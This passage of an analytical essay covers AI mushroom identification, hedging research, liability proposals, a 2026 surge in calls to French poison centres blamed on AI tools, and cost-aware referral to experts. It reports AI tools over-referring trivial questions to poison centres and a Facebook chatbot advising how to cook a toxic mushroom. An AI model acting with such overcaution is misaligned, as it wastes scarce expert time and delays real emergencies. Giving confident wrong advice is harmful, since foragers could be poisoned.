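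The wording of doubt also matters. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The first-person wording reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, but some still followed them. Even a few people doing so is too many when the answer is that a mushroom is edible, so hedging the name of an edible species is no substitute for withholding it.

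A long answer can weaken the effect of its hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. They also found that wording that matched the model's confidence helped people judge which answers were right. Details like ChatGPT's remarks about feathery leaves in the hemlock case could make a wrong name convincing.

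Showing people a set of candidate labels has had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared conformal prediction sets with a single guess and with a fixed number of top guesses. On easy pictures, people who saw the sets were no more accurate than the others, and sometimes less. The sets helped somewhat on pictures unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. A set of three mushrooms, one of them deadly, might therefore help a user, but a set of forty probably wouldn't.

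All four experiments measured whether people gave the right answer or agreed with the machine. But a forager who gets the name wrong is still safe if they throw the mushroom away. A further experiment is needed that shows people the six messages in the table at random and asks whether they would cook the mushroom, with enough poisonous ones to compare the errors. The participants would need to be hungry, or at least like mushrooms, because someone with nothing to gain from eating one has little reason to risk it.

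### Disclosure and liability

Claypool, writing for Public Citizen, makes three demands of companies that sell AI products as sources of truthful information. First, they should disclose when AI produced content, even if that content ends up in a book or video. Second, they should constantly remind users that AI makes mistakes and, for high-risk uses such as mushroom identification, measure error rates before release and publish them. Third, they should be liable for harm caused by false information, and should not use fine print to force users into private arbitration or stop them from suing as a group.

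Disclosure of AI use would help readers of a foraging guide more than users of an app, who generally know that software named their mushroom. The demand for error rates is more useful, if the company publishes the right one. The invented Tool A described earlier was 90.5% accurate but labeled 40% of poisonous mushrooms edible. Its maker could meet a loosely worded disclosure rule by advertising only the accuracy figure. A better rule would require the false-edible rate, the coverage and the kind of photographs used in the test.

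Constant reminders are harder to defend when every answer carries the same one, because it has the same weakness that a general caution would have in the Doubao case. Claypool is right, though, that a line in the terms of use doesn't help someone standing in a wood.

Liability would give companies a reason to test for false-edible errors, but an injured user first has to show what answer the tool gave. Neither SoraNews24's report of the Japanese case nor any of the three Wuhan accounts names the tool. Apps would have to keep each photograph and answer, along with the model version, to provide that evidence. Liability could also lead to too many referrals, because a company that pays for every poisoning but not for needless phone calls will tell nearly everyone to phone.

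Google's published position on AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine writes above ordinary results, relies on disclaimers and referral. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that "AI responses may include mistakes". Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google has also said the summaries tell people when it's important to seek expert advice or verify what they read. Gregory complains that Google gives too little prominence to the warning that its medical advice may be wrong.

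Among makers of dedicated mushroom apps, FungiVision's developers chose to hide its scores, while the maker of Mushroom Identifier advertises high accuracy.

### French poison centres after 23 July 2026

French poison centres soon made the opposite complaint to Gregory's, that AI was sending people to experts too readily. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 23 July 2026. In July and August, calls rose by 78% in Marseille, 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon and 22% in Toulouse, according to Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. By late November, Katharina Von Fabeck, head of the Marseille centre, put the increase there at 140%.

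Many of the calls were about ordinary food. Callers in Paris asked whether they could eat a yoghurt a day past its date, or a salad that had contained a slug. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, told the agency that at least half of callers said they had consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologised for ringing about something that seemed harmless to them, and said the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

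The centres were not designed to take these referred cases. The Marseille centre gets 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 in the evening, and one person covers the night. It has a single line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. Two doctors have stopped working shifts at the Paris centre. On 14 October the centres' association asked the health ministry for another €2 million a year, and the ministry replied that it was studying solutions.

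Later reports give somewhat different numbers. Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, treats Marseille's 140% as a daily peak and writes that calls in Toulouse doubled or tripled, to between 250 and 300 a day. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*, reports that Marseille averages 200 calls a day, twice the earlier level. The Marseille figures are compatible if the increase has grown since the summer. In Toulouse, calls would have had to rise steeply after August to get from a 22% increase to double or triple the earlier level, and Korvaul gives no dates for that rise.

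### How much of the increase is due to AI?

The centres counted their calls, but they inferred from the timing and from what callers told them that AI was the cause.

As a rough check using the Paris figures, suppose calls doubled from 100 to 200 and half of the callers had consulted AI. Those 100 callers would match the whole increase, but some of them would have called anyway after finding the number on an ordinary web page. Doubling was also Langrand's maximum figure for the rise. If calls rose by only 50%, from 100 to 150, the 75 callers who had consulted AI would outnumber the 50 extra calls, so consulting AI can't be the reason for all 75 calls.

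Google's launch was national, so it doesn't by itself explain why the summer increase in Marseille was more than three times that in Toulouse. The AI tools may have given some centres' numbers more often than others'. The centres may also have counted calls differently, and the press reports don't give the earlier period used for comparison. If it was the spring, summer holidays could account for part of the rise.

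Mushrooms probably account for little of the increase in calls. July and August come before the main mushroom season, and Anses's 700 mushroom poisonings between the start of September and 21 October average about 14 a day nationwide. Antipov's figures imply around 100 extra calls a day in Marseille alone. Worried people who hadn't been poisoned would add to the mushroom calls, but a great many of them would have to call to explain the increase.

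Staff already code every call, so the centres could compare the share of trivial exposures before and after 23 July. A comparison with countries where Google launched the feature on other dates would help separate its effect from that of ChatGPT, which French users had long before the summer. AI is the most likely main cause of the surge, but its share of the increase will be unknown until someone makes these comparisons.

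Korvaul attributes the AI tools' behaviour to their makers' wish to avoid legal responsibility, but offers no evidence from the companies. The behaviour could equally come from training that rewards cautious medical answers. The centres have asked Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude to improve their tools' answers. None had replied by 26 November, when the agency published its report.

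Google can change AI Overviews for particular questions. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that Google removed them for two searches about normal liver test results after the Guardian found some of the health information misleading. Google could also remove them for questions about out-of-date yoghurt or a slug in a salad, but it would be better for the overview to answer, because most people asking these questions don't need a toxicologist.

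### Deferring to a busy expert

Engineers call the general problem learning to defer. A model that defers passes a case to a human, and the training takes account of how well that human is likely to do. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel used the term in *Predict Responsibly*, from 2018. In the simplest version, the model should defer when

expected loss if the model answers > expected loss if the expert answers + cost of the expert's time

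Referring a case to an expert differs from ordinary abstention because the expert's ability matters too. If a photograph shows too little for anyone to identify the mushroom, the app should ask for another view or the whole specimen instead of sending the photograph to a mycologist.

When experts can take only some cases, the system should refer those where an expert would prevent the most harm. Suppose five cases arrive and one expert has time for two. The losses in this example are invented and cover the likely outcomes with and without the expert's help.

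| Case | Model's confidence in its answer | Expected loss without the expert | Expected loss with the expert | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolete for a nature survey | 35% | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Pale mushroom that the forager will throw away if in doubt | 50% | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Slug in a salad | 60% | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Pale mushroom that the forager means to cook tonight | 70% | $3,000 | $300 | $2,700 |
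| Mushroom that someone ate four hours ago | 90% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

If a system refers the cases with the lowest confidence, it sends the expert the bolete and the first pale mushroom, for a total gain of $16. If it refers the cases with the largest gain, it sends the last two, for a total of $17,700. The most urgent case is also the one in which the model is most confident. It is urgent because a 10% chance of error matters far more once somebody has eaten the mushroom. To rank cases by gain, an app has to ask whether anyone has eaten the mushroom or plans to.

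*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that estimates how likely the model and each expert are to be wrong about a case, then assigns cases to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It was tested on fraud detection with simulated analysts. A mushroom identification service would have a harder job because it doesn't know in advance how many people will call.

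Waiting times show why even a moderate number of needless calls can do harm. Suppose one person answers a phone line and can handle μ = 10 calls an hour. If calls arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour and vary randomly in length, the average wait in hours is

λ / (μ(μ − λ))

With 5 calls an hour, the wait is 5 / (10 × 5) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. The table applies the French increases to this imaginary line.

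| Increase in calls | Calls an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 minutes |
| 22% | 6.1 | 9 minutes |
| 33% | 6.65 | 12 minutes |
| 51% | 7.55 | 18 minutes |
| 78% | 8.9 | 49 minutes |
| 140% | 12 | Keeps growing |

At 12 calls an hour, the queue grows by two people every hour, although in practice some would hang up. If better AI answers prevented half of the extra calls in the 78% row, the average wait under the same formula would fall from 49 minutes to about 14.

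Each referral therefore takes up the expert's time and delays everyone else in the queue. When the line is quiet, a chatbot can refer a doubtful case without much delay to others, but on a busy evening the same referral may hold up a doctor with a patient in a coma. A separate line for doctors would greatly shorten their wait. In this example, if one of the 8.9 callers an hour is a doctor and always goes next, that doctor waits about 6 minutes on average instead of 49.

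The French centres are also considering a recorded greeting that asks callers without symptoms to ring back in office hours. This would suit the yoghurt callers but endanger anyone who has just eaten a death cap, because they would feel well for hours. The greeting would need an exception for wild mushrooms and other slow poisons. Antipov says the doctors are reluctant to discourage calls because they might miss a real poisoning.

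### Who can look at the mushroom

Who to contact depends on whether anyone has eaten the mushroom. If someone has, the first call should be to a poison centre or the emergency services, since doctors may need to start treatment before anybody knows the species. The Paris centre is open 24 hours a day and helps diagnose and treat about 40,000 poisonings a year. It covers the Paris region, French Guiana and the French Antilles, and seven other centres cover the rest of France.

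Americans can ring their poison centres for free or use the online tool webPOISONCONTROL. For plants, Poison Control tells users to enter the botanical name, because quite different plants can share a common name. But if the botanical name comes from an app that has misidentified the plant, the tool will give advice about the wrong plant.

Poison centres are much less useful for checking a harvest before eating it. A centre's toxicologists may not include a mycologist, as in Florida, and a caller can't describe a volva that was left in the ground when the mushroom was picked.

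For emergencies, Poison Control directs people to a Facebook group called "Poisons Help; Emergency Identification for Mushrooms & Plants". Its volunteers identify what a person or an animal has eaten or touched, but they don't give medical or veterinary advice and aren't affiliated with Poison Control. They ask for the location, the patient's age and estimated weight, the time since exposure, and any symptoms and when each began. They also want clear, well-lit photographs from several angles, with a coin or ruler for scale. Photographs of mushrooms should show the habitat, the whole specimen, and the details of the cap, gills and stem.

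An identification app could collect all of this while the user still has it open, and send it in one message. Most of it would also help a poison centre by saving time on calls, where staff now have to question the caller and code the case from scratch.

Other Facebook groups answer questions that aren't emergencies, but a reply there may not come from a person. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* describes FungiFriend, a chatbot in a popular identification group that suggested sautéing an arsenic-accumulating mushroom in butter. Someone who leaves an app to get a human opinion could get another model's guess, so groups that take referrals need to label automated replies or keep them out.

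Foragers in Switzerland can take their mushrooms to an official inspection point before eating them, and an inspector examines the specimens themselves. *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox*, from the Swiss poison centre Tox Info Suisse, calls this the only safe way to identify wild mushrooms. It also warns against relying on home tests, such as dipping a silver spoon in the pan or checking whether slugs have nibbled the mushrooms.

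An inspector has most of the evidence that a photograph lacks, provided the forager has dug up the whole base. The inspector can also reject one bad specimen in a basket of good ones, whereas the forager would have photographed only the best-looking specimens. The service catches errors before the meal, while a poison centre usually hears of them afterwards.

Foragers can use an inspection point only if it is open and nearby. VAPKO, the association of the Swiss inspection bodies, is petitioning to stop the points from closing, and Tox Info Suisse asked its readers to sign the petition in July 2026. Each closure would leave more foragers, like the man at the botanical garden, with nobody to check their mushrooms and a phone that will give an answer at once.
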